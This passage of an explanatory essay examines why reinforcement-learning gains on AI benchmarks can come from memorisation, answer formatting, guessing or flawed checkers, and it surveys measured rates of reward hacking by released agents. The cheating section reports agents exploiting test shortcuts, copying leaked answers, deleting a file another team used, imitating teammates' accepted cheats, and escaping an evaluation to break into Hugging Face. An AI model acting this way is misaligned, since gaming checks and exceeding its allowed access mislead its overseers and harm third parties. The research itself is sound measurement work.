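The result holds even if the new program makes some mistakes. The share was 77% when language models, rather than the program, read a sample of the responses. It was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, because the trained models followed that instruction more often.

The 82% doesn't apply to published results in general. Lyu wrote the prompts and used some marking programs on benchmarks they weren't designed for. On a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. The starting model in that pair already boxed its answers when asked. A gain from format is therefore largest when the starting model is bad at following the test's instructions, and it disappears with sensible marking.

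A habit of guessing can also raise a score. Suppose a model skips 40 questions out of 100 and gets half of the other 60 right, for a score of 30%. If training makes it answer every question and it gets 10% of those 40 right, its score rises to 34%, even though it is no better at the 60 it already answered.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong form of this on factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, the first model's accuracy was 17.4% and the second's was 17.1%. DeepSeek-R1 also skipped far fewer questions than its predecessor (81 against 480), but it was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%). A model trained to imitate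 R1's solutions also lost the tendency to abstain, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause.

### Training on the test questions themselves

A direct way to measure recall is to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's practice questions and another on the test questions, then give both the test. If the training works by fixing particular answers in memory, the second copy should do much better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, did this with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They call the difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

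gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on practice questions) / score after training on the test.

They ran the comparison with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers. The larger model's scores were:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, practice questions | GRPO, test questions | Fine-tuning, practice questions | Fine-tuning, test questions |
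|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | 42.00% | 64.20% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 75.36% | 79.04% |
| DeepScaler (competition maths) | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 23.51% | 36.76% |

With GRPO, the gap on MATH was −0.05%, so training on the test itself brought no advantage. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was 34.6%. Reinforcement learning also produced small gaps with another algorithm, with a Llama model, and on questions about medicine and logic.

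The contrast with fine-tuning is harder to interpret than it looks, because fine-tuning mostly made the model worse. Even after fine-tuning on the MATH test questions, the model scored lower than it had before. On HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions, the scores before and after fine-tuning on the test match to two decimal places at both model sizes, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem affects the near-tie between the two GRPO runs on MATH.

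*Rethinking RL Evaluation* treats this tie as a failure of the benchmarks, since unseen questions are no longer a harder test than seen ones. But we would also hope to see a tie if the model had learned a method from the practice questions. The tie does show that the GRPO gains did not come from memorizing questions during that training, though the base model may have memorized some of them earlier. It cannot separate familiarity with the task from skill, because the practice and test questions share a format.

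When trained on only a tenth of the practice questions, the model scored 73.64% on MATH, achieving 92% of the gain it made with the full set. Improving this much from so little data suggests that training mainly brought out existing ability. On GSM8K, however, a tenth of the questions produced only about a tenth of the gain, so the explanation may differ between benchmarks.

These runs also bear on premise 2. Even after reinforcement learning on the exact test questions, the model still got 26% of MATH and more than half of DeepScaler wrong, so neither benchmark was close to saturated. But the runs were short. The model attempted each question 25 times, five in each of five passes through the data. If it had a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt, there was a 78% chance that all 25 attempts would fail.

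### Giving every model the same practice

If familiarity gives some models an advantage, an evaluator can try to remove it by letting every model practise before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) developed this method, which later work calls "train-before-test", in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test when preparing a model, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. They consider this acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's items.

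They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted this equation:

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how many more points newer models score with equal computing power. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

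Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage was no longer statistically significant. They also recreated the original difference by fine-tuning only some of the older models on the practice material.

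Another of their experiments helps to separate familiarity from recall. On ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had no visible advantage over older ones when the researchers scored the probability of each complete answer. When they gave the same questions lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models did better. Memorized questions should have helped in both formats, so the advantage probably came from practice with lettered options.

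Equal practice can also even out real differences in skill, though. If one student has studied algebra for a year and another has not, giving both a year of algebra may equalize their marks, but that wouldn't mean the first student had learned only exam technique. Similarly, practising on 600,000 maths problems can teach a model mathematics. Equal scores after the practice show that the older models could catch up, but they don't show that the newer models' earlier lead was fake.

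Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accordingly describe a model's score after fine-tuning as a measure of its potential. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning.

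This helps someone choosing a model to adapt for a new purpose. The ordinary score matters more to someone who plans to use the model as it comes, since they won't get the prepared version. The method might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, practice before testing leads to a stable outcome in which models rank by their underlying quality. In the paper's model of competing developers, current benchmarks offer no such stable outcome.

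### Practice without an answer key

Good practice material is hard to find for many reasoning tests. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that the same small Qwen model's MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection of reasoning problems it was fine-tuned on. They therefore use reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, without revealing the answers.

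In this method, the model first trains on a single question with a known answer, to learn what the test requires. It then makes many attempts at each remaining question, and its most common answer serves as the answer key. If 7 of 16 attempts at a question give 72 and no other answer is as common, those 7 earn the reward, whether or not 72 is right. Majority voting can make a model more consistent on a question it usually gets right, but when the most common answer is wrong, it reinforces the mistake.

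Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other researchers had fine-tuned from it with supervised or reinforcement learning. In the original papers, the fine-tuned models scored an average of 27.07 points higher than the base model. After all the models had the same practice, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned models. The pattern was similar for a smaller Qwen model and for some Llama models.

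Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were an exception and kept a consistent lead. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to solve more problems by imitating a stronger one.

The results are good evidence that most of these reinforcement learning recipes taught the base model little that it couldn't learn from a brief run without an answer key. But this doesn't make all 27 points superficial. The second stage is itself reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between two kinds of trained model. A more reliable model is also useful, even if it learned no new method.

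Recall may have helped the base model too. It belonged to the model family that had memorized much of MATH-500, and majority voting had raised its score by 27.1 points in *Spurious Rewards*. To check whether practice had merely fitted the model to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained it on half of MATH-500 and tested it on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. This result does not rule out recall from pretraining, which would affect both halves, but they also tested the model on AIME 2025, where memorization is much less likely.

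The same method can reveal ability that an ordinary test misses. Base models at first scored poorly on a benchmark of clinical cases, where a model must diagnose a patient from the history, examination and test results. Wang and Heckel report that after practice, the models' accuracy was comparable to human doctors'. Low scores, like high ones, can therefore reflect how familiar a model is with the task.

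### Scores from unequal tests

The 27-point lead came from scores in different papers, and such scores are often not comparable. Tu and colleagues point out that some papers give a trained model many attempts at each question and the base model only one or a few. For example, a model that solves a question 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), without any training.

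They retested several published models on AIME 2024 with the same checker, matched settings and 32 separate attempts per question, and averaged the results:

| Model | Published score | Score in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% |

The largest difference is about 16 points, and the last model did slightly better in the retest. Some of this is chance, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and changing the random seed or sampling settings alone can move a score by three to five points. The published scores were also averaged in different ways, so the table does not show that anyone cheated.

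Tu and colleagues still consider RLVR effective in domains with good checkers. They think researchers should treat claims about improved reasoning as provisional until they have matched the number of attempts, tracked how often models decline to answer, and checked for contamination. Recall remains a problem with more recent models. Given only 80% of each problem's text, Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of MATH-500 correctly, but none of AIME 2025.

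### Evidence for skill

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new comes from material it cannot have memorized. Sun and colleagues' model learned to solve factory puzzles in a language invented for the experiment, after failing in thousands of attempts before training. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with newly generated arithmetic, training with correct rewards raised the model's performance above what it could previously achieve even with repeated attempts. Training with random rewards did not, so the checker's verdicts must have mattered. Both experiments used test problems of the same type as the training problems, so they don't show how far the skill extends.

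A modest form of transfer is from hard problems to easy ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* sorted maths problems into five levels of difficulty, trained separate models on each level, and tested them on equal numbers of problems from all five. The figures for levels 1 to 4 below are averages:

| Training problems | 3B model, levels 1–4 | 3B model, level 5 | 7B model, levels 1–4 | 7B model, level 5 |
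|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 22.5% | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| Level 1 (easiest) | 81.9% | 32.5% | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 86.3% | 47.5% | 88.8% | 52.5% |

Training on the hardest problems helped slightly with easier ones, and training on the easiest did little for the larger model at any level. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 questions per level, so the larger model's gain on levels 1 to 4 is about four questions out of 160. The researchers also used this test to choose which saved version of each model to report, which tends to inflate the results. In another comparison on different problems, training the larger model on level 5 raised its average on the four easier levels by less than a point.

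In the same paper, the researchers tested transfer between topics by training the models on 2,000 closely related problems and sorting other problems into five groups by how similar their text was to the training set. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group, then 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25 on the next three, and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each group had 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two questions and could be chance. The decline in gains as similarity fell is more convincing, particularly because the smaller model showed the same pattern.

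*Rethinking RL Evaluation* also changed the rules of familiar problems. One problem defines average speed as time divided by distance and asks for the average speed of a car that travels 120 km in two hours. The trained model used the usual formula and answered 60 instead of 1/60. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on standard problems to 41.2% on altered ones. The drop shows a strong reliance on familiar formulas, but the comparison doesn't include a score for the model before training, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

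Transfer to other subjects is harder to establish. In Lyu's study, a gain of 4.0 points remained once format no longer counted, which is some evidence that training on maths can help with general multiple-choice questions. The 32-billion-parameter pair kept almost all of its gain. Tu and colleagues cite a study in which maths, code and science benefited from training in other areas, while logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables improved meaningfully only when the training included them. Pretraining had probably included far more maths and code than logic puzzles, which again suggests that reinforcement learning transfers best to areas where the base model already has some ability.

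Nearly all of these experiments used small open models, as did those on where training stalls, because researchers need access to a model before and after training, which the leading developers rarely give. Many used Qwen models that had memorized popular maths benchmarks. Larger models may already follow a test's format before reinforcement learning begins, as Lyu's 32-billion-parameter base model did when asked, so they would have less to gain from learning it. But familiarity from purchased training tasks could affect the leading models' scores in ways that these experiments would not detect.

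## When the checker accepts wrong work

Models that recall an answer or know a test's format still have to give the right answer. A score can also rise because the checker accepts wrong work.

A checker gives a false positive when it passes wrong work, such as a program that handles the inputs in the unit tests but fails on others. It gives a false negative when it fails correct work, such as a maths answer that the marking program misses because the model didn't put it in a box. SWE-bench Verified has both problems. OpenAI's audit found that some of its tests reject correct repairs, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites another audit in which 28.5% of the benchmark's tasks accepted an incorrect repair.

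Either kind of checker error shifts the score in a single evaluation, but the two have different effects in training. If the checker rejects correct work (a false negative), the model fails to learn a method that works or learns to avoid it. If the checker accepts wrong work (a false positive), training makes that kind of work more common, so the next batch of attempts contains more of it to reward. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever passes, and wrong work that passes is often easier to produce than a correct solution.

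### Two strategies and a loophole

Suppose a model can either attempt a set of tasks honestly or exploit the checker. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and each pass is a real solution. The exploit always passes but never solves the task. Before training, the model uses the exploit in 0.1% of attempts.

The penalty that keeps a model close to its original version is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a weight β. If training can change only how often the model uses each strategy, the best balance between reward and penalty is

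new share ∝ old share × exp(pass rate / β).

At β = 0.1, the honest strategy gets a weight of 0.999 × e³ = 20.07 and the exploit gets 0.001 × e¹⁰ = 22.03. The exploit's new share is 22.03 / (22.03 + 20.07), or about 52%. The score is that 52% plus 30% of the remaining 48%, which comes to 67%. A smaller β allows the model to move further:

| Penalty weight β | Exploit's share of attempts | Score | Tasks really solved |
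|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 3.2% | 32% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 67% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 99.9% | less than 0.1% |

In the last row the benchmark has saturated, as premise 2 predicts, and the model solves almost nothing.

Testing the checker before training would have given little warning of the exploit, because only about one pass in 300 came from it. At β = 0.1, nearly four passes in five come from it, although the checker has not changed.

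The harder the honest work is, the larger the exploit's advantage. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the exploit's share at β = 0.1 would rise only to about 0.3%. Exploits therefore have the largest advantage on tasks the model can't yet do, where honest training also has the most trouble getting started. The model must also try the exploit at least once, because training can't reinforce a strategy that never appears. If 0.1% of attempts used the exploit, it would appear about once every two steps with batches of 512, the size used in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

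The example leaves out that real training also makes honest attempts more successful. If this happens soon enough, it reduces the exploit's advantage.

### Training on checkers with known faults

Researchers usually can't tell how accurate a checker's marks are, because they have no better marks to compare them with. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task with exact answers to compare against. A model had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, by citing which of the request's ten features mattered. Only 124,416 different requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each one.

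The true reward combined precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (how much of a sufficient reason the explanation included). The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps on these exact marks, and trained other copies on marks from deliberately weakened checkers. The exact checker scored every attempt in the background. The model's true reward was 0.731 before this training, and the table gives the results of one run per checker:

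| Checker used in training | Its own mark at the end | True reward on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.838 |
| Language model as judge | 1.00 | 0.865 |
| Missing one of the access rules | 0.62 | 0.875 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.52 | 0.678 |
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Rewards recall only | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Rewards any sufficient set of features | 1.00 | 0.667 |

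The recall-only checker gave credit for relevant features and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and its average number of citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4. On unseen rules, this checker gave it 0.974 when the true reward was 0.692. The model was only slightly worse than at the start, but two runs on exact marks averaged 0.871, so most of the gap was improvement that the model never made. The checker in the last row had a similar loophole, since citing nearly every feature is always sufficient. One explanation written late in training cited eight features when three had decided the case.

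Random errors did about as much harm as padding, but they also kept the checker's own marks low. A developer who saw a final mark of 0.52 would suspect a problem. The padded explanations got nearly perfect marks, so the developer would have no warning.

The checker that looked only for "allow" or "block" caused a different failure. Nearly every explanation already contained the right word, so all the attempts in a group got the same mark, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal.

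Two of the faulty checkers, the language model and the checker with a missing rule, did no measurable harm. Both often gave the wrong mark, but they still tended to rank better explanations above worse ones. GRPO-style training depends mostly on that ranking because it compares attempts within a group. The result for the language model comes from a single run.

Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to mark too high or too low. For the same amount of misranking that reached the training updates, checkers that marked too high did 2.3 times as much damage. They also did more damage in replications with other software and another model, though the amount varied widely. The checker in the last row reduced true reward by 0.218 in the original set-up and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs. None of the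 models had more than about 4 billion parameters, so the direction of the effect is better established than how large it would be in large models.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

False positives aren't always the worse error. Suppose a checker fails right answers at random with probability g and passes wrong answers at random with probability f. The average reward is 1 − g for right work and f for wrong work, so the advantage of being right is

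1 − f − g.

With both error rates at 10%, right work still earns 0.8 more on average than wrong work. Random errors weaken the signal but don't change its direction, because they don't favour any particular kind of wrong answer. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study that found random errors of up to 15% tolerable when marking final answers, and an experiment on GSM8K in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives.

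False positives become dangerous when the same kind of wrong work passes reliably, since a model can learn to produce it. An overall error rate of 5% could come from a checker that errs at random or from one that always accepts a trick used in 5% of attempts.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, show the same difference without any training. They generated N candidate programs, let a checker pick the best, and then measured how good that program really was. If a checker's scores are an imperfect but unbiased guide, with correlation ρ to real quality and both following a normal distribution, then

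expected quality of the chosen program = ρ × expected top score among N.

If we measure quality in standard deviations above average, a checker whose scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with true quality gives half the benefit of a perfect one. More candidates still always help, so if quality falls as the number of candidates N grows, the checker must be making systematic errors.

Their first test used short programs built from six arithmetic operations. One checker ran each program on eight inputs. The other was a simple statistical model that predicted a program's quality from its length and operations. A program picked at random scored 0.079 on average. With 2,048 candidates, the choice of the checker that ran the programs scored 0.831. The statistical model's choices improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, ending at 0.104, even though the scores it gave them kept rising.

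This comparison makes checking by execution look more reliable than it usually is. The experiment defined real quality by the eight inputs, so the execution checker could not be wrong. Ordinary unit tests only sample a program's behaviour, so a faulty program can pass them all.

The fall in quality also did not recur in a larger test with about 10 billion possible programs. The quality of the programs chosen by the weak checker levelled off at about 0.19, while the quality of those chosen by a stronger statistical checker reached 0.357 at 4,096 candidates and was still improving. A better checker can therefore withstand more optimization, at least over this range. However, Reddy and Karmakar report a collapse under GRPO, in which the real reward fell by 90% as the scores from a fixed learned checker rose.

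Another of their experiments shows that code can fool the checker without being written to do so. From 32 ordinary attempts at each programming problem, they picked the program that a language-model judge had overrated the most. On average, the judge had scored these programs 0.527 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead told a model to write subtly wrong code to deceive the judge, most of the code was correct.

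### Rising scores and falling correctness

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training on a flawed checker makes a model worse. Let p be the share of answers the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of answers that are right is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 50% to 70% and q from 20% to 50%, the score rises by 20 points, but the share of right answers falls from 40% to 35%.

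For a small training step, correctness falls when

p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p).

The left side is the loss from accepted answers shifting towards wrong ones, and the right side is the gain from more answers passing. Wrong answers that pass contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so as that share grows, it can grow faster. In a simplified simulation, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout the recorded run.

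Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The researchers designed the experiment to produce this outcome. The prompts contained the exploit, and the model had already been trained on a mixture in which 30% of the examples used it. The result shows how completely a common exploit can take over, but not how often one would become common in ordinary training.

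More generally, no monitor that relies only on the records of a training run can detect whether the checker is accepting wrong answers, however detailed those records are. Suppose the same model is trained with the same checker in two cases, one where every accepted answer is right and one where half are wrong. The checker gives the same marks in both, so the updates, the later attempts and the logs follow the same pattern too.

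The developer needs information from outside the checker. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers to see whether they were actually correct, and used the results to adjust the training. Auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter raised it to 95.2%. Their audits were always right, but a person reviewing a long piece of software will miss some errors, which would weaken the correction.

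### A limit on the gap between the score and the truth

A mathematical bound relates a checker's error to the difference between measured and true reward. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, a position paper, derive it from three assumptions:

- The reward always lies between −C and C.
- Training maximizes the average reward according to the checker's record of outcomes.
- The KL divergence between the outcomes the checker records and the true outcomes is at most ε.

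The difference in average reward can't exceed 2C times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(ε/2). Together they give

|measured reward − true reward| ≤ C√(2ε).

With pass/fail marks and C = 1, a divergence of 0.01 guarantees that the score is within about 14 points of the true value. To guarantee that it is within one point, the divergence ε would have to be 0.00005, because halving the maximum gap requires dividing ε by four.

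This bound is useful only when the divergence ε is small, and training can increase ε by changing the kind of work the checker has to mark. In the two-strategy example, ε is about 0.0000024 before training, and the bound correctly places the score within 0.2 points of the truth. After training at β = 0.1, ε is about 0.71, roughly 300,000 times larger, and the real gap is 52 points. The bound still holds, but it now allows a gap of 119 points on a 100-point scale.

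The bound is therefore useful only if we know ε for the trained model. Measuring ε requires the true outcomes, and anyone who has those can report the true score directly. The result is better read as a reason to reduce a checker's errors than as evidence that a particular score is trustworthy.

### How often released models cheat

The controlled experiments used small models or artificial loopholes. Evaluators have also measured how often released models cheat when cheating is possible.

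In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results for 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its reward-hacking benchmark reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Some of the rates below come from Gray Swan's page, and the others from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian:

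| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences at the top are too small to mean much. The figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in only one of five runs of a single scenario would score 0.8%. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than passing a flawed checker. In one example from Faisal, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

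Rates were much higher on the benchmark introduced in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). Agents built statistical models to predict values in a table and tried to maximize their score on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that would raise this score but fail on a hidden test set. In one task, many rows in the public test set had near-copies in the training data, so an agent could copy the answers without finding a general pattern.

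Language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's figure is misleadingly low because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, its rate was 46.8%. The hidden data support the judges' labels. On the tasks scored by accuracy, hacked runs typically scored 25 points lower on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with half a point for the others.

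Half the prompts asked only for a high score, and the other half explicitly warned against such shortcuts. The warning lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, to 54.0%, so the agents were not simply doing what they had been told. The warning had the largest effect on GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

Cheating can account for a large part of a published score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reviewed attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Giving the models a list of prohibited behaviour and warning them that cheating would count as failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

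Estimates of cheating also depend on how thorough the review is. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US government's standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST warns that its review tool may have missed cases. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats its figures as minimum estimates because the language model that screens its transcripts can miss cheating.

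In the best-known case, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA describes this as a search for the answers. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Does reinforcement learning always lead to hacking?

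The spread from 0.8% to 62.8% is hard to square with the claim that reinforcement learning inevitably produces frequent cheating, because all the leading developers use it as a standard stage of training. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that a developer's choices matter too, probably including how carefully it builds its training tasks. NIST says that developers must design these tasks so that models don't settle on unintended ways to earn a high reward.

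But a model that rarely cheats in one test may cheat more often in another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that hardly ever took the shortcuts on standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. This fits the two-strategy example, where the exploit's advantage grows as honest success becomes rarer. The BaitBench results partly fit it too. Hacking fell from 70.7% to 47.9% as the datasets grew and the real pattern became easier to find, although one of the three tasks did not follow this trend.

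Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted can also make agents more likely to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32% of agents that had not. The cheating rate of agents evaluated alone could therefore be very different from the rate of the same agents in a team.

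These figures also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. None of the tests compares a model before and after that training, and the models differ in many other ways. A developer may have lowered its models' cheating rates by training against known forms of cheating. That could leave other forms untouched or teach models to aim for whatever their grader rewards (see "Safety tests as training targets").

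The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning will strengthen an exploit if the model finds it, the checker reliably accepts it, and it gets more reward than honest work. Developers can often remove one of these conditions. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environments cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks. Such changes work for loopholes that someone has already found, but they don't show how many remain.

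### Proof assistants and the wrong theorem

Formal proof seems to avoid the problem of checkers accepting wrong work. In a proof assistant, a small core program called the kernel checks every step. Reddy and Karmakar write that a proof checker "cannot be flattered". A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, unless the kernel has a bug or the proof brings in extra assumptions.

The formal statement may still differ from the intended one. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when translating the theorem into formal language, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. A model could disprove the formal statement in one line, and the proof assistant would correctly accept the disproof.

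Software has the same problem. Suppose a model must write a sorting program and prove that its output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets this requirement, and the proof is easy. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The proof assistant has made no error, but the test has produced a false positive because the program doesn't sort its input.

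How much a mistranslated theorem matters depends on who writes the formal statement. If people or a separate program write the statements in advance, the model can exploit only the mistakes already in them. A valid proof of a mistranslated theorem is still sound mathematics, so the model may learn something useful from it. The mistake does more harm to the benchmark score, which counts the proof as a solution to the original problem. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, it can earn a reward by choosing an easier statement, so training will favour translations that make the problem easy.

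Automatic translation makes these errors harder to rule out. Reddy and Karmakar recount that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on millions of problems that a program had translated into formal statements. Nobody could read millions of translations, but people can check the ones that matter most, which is usually far less work than checking the proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line, but its proof runs to more than a hundred pages.

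Proof assistants therefore remove most of the errors in checking an argument, but people still have the smaller job of checking what the argument is about. This works only when someone can write the task as a formal statement. Reddy and Karmakar's example is the claim that a drug target is promising, which no one yet knows how to translate into a theorem.

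## What a score still measures after models are trained towards it

Even when the checker makes no mistakes, training can raise a benchmark score more than it raises the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but the law's popular wording, that a measure stops working once it becomes a target, does not explain why this happens or how much information the measure loses. Both questions matter for premise 4, because a score that overstates ability may still rank two models correctly.

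### Four ways for a score to lose touch with ability

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. On a benchmark, the proxy is the score and the goal is the ability it is meant to measure. The paper describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

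Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. Anyone who picks the highest scores also picks favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who drafts players on height alone and gets some tall players who can't play. Similarly, the model at the top of a leaderboard is probably both able and lucky in its questions, so its true lead is probably smaller than its measured lead. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct for, because Bayes' theorem gives the size of the correction if the amount of noise is known.

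Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings no longer track the damage. SWE-bench Verified may have a similar limit at about 84%. Higher scores require passing its flawed tasks, and passing those may depend more on recall than on programming.

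In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. A teacher who drills students in general test-taking technique raises their marks on two different tests but makes the two sets of marks less closely related. Training a model to put its answers in a box has the same effect when the marking program reads only boxes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but a model rewarded for length will write longer answers that are no more informative.

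Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the usual story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A developer that wants a record score for publicity is in a similar position to the breeders. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect to see their models manipulate the proxy themselves, because the models were not capable enough, but agents have since learned to exploit checkers.

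### When more training makes the model worse

In all four cases, the score becomes a worse guide to ability, but ability may still be improving. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the separate question of whether further training on an imperfect measure eventually does harm. It distinguishes the proxy reward, which training maximizes, from the true reward, which the designer cares about.

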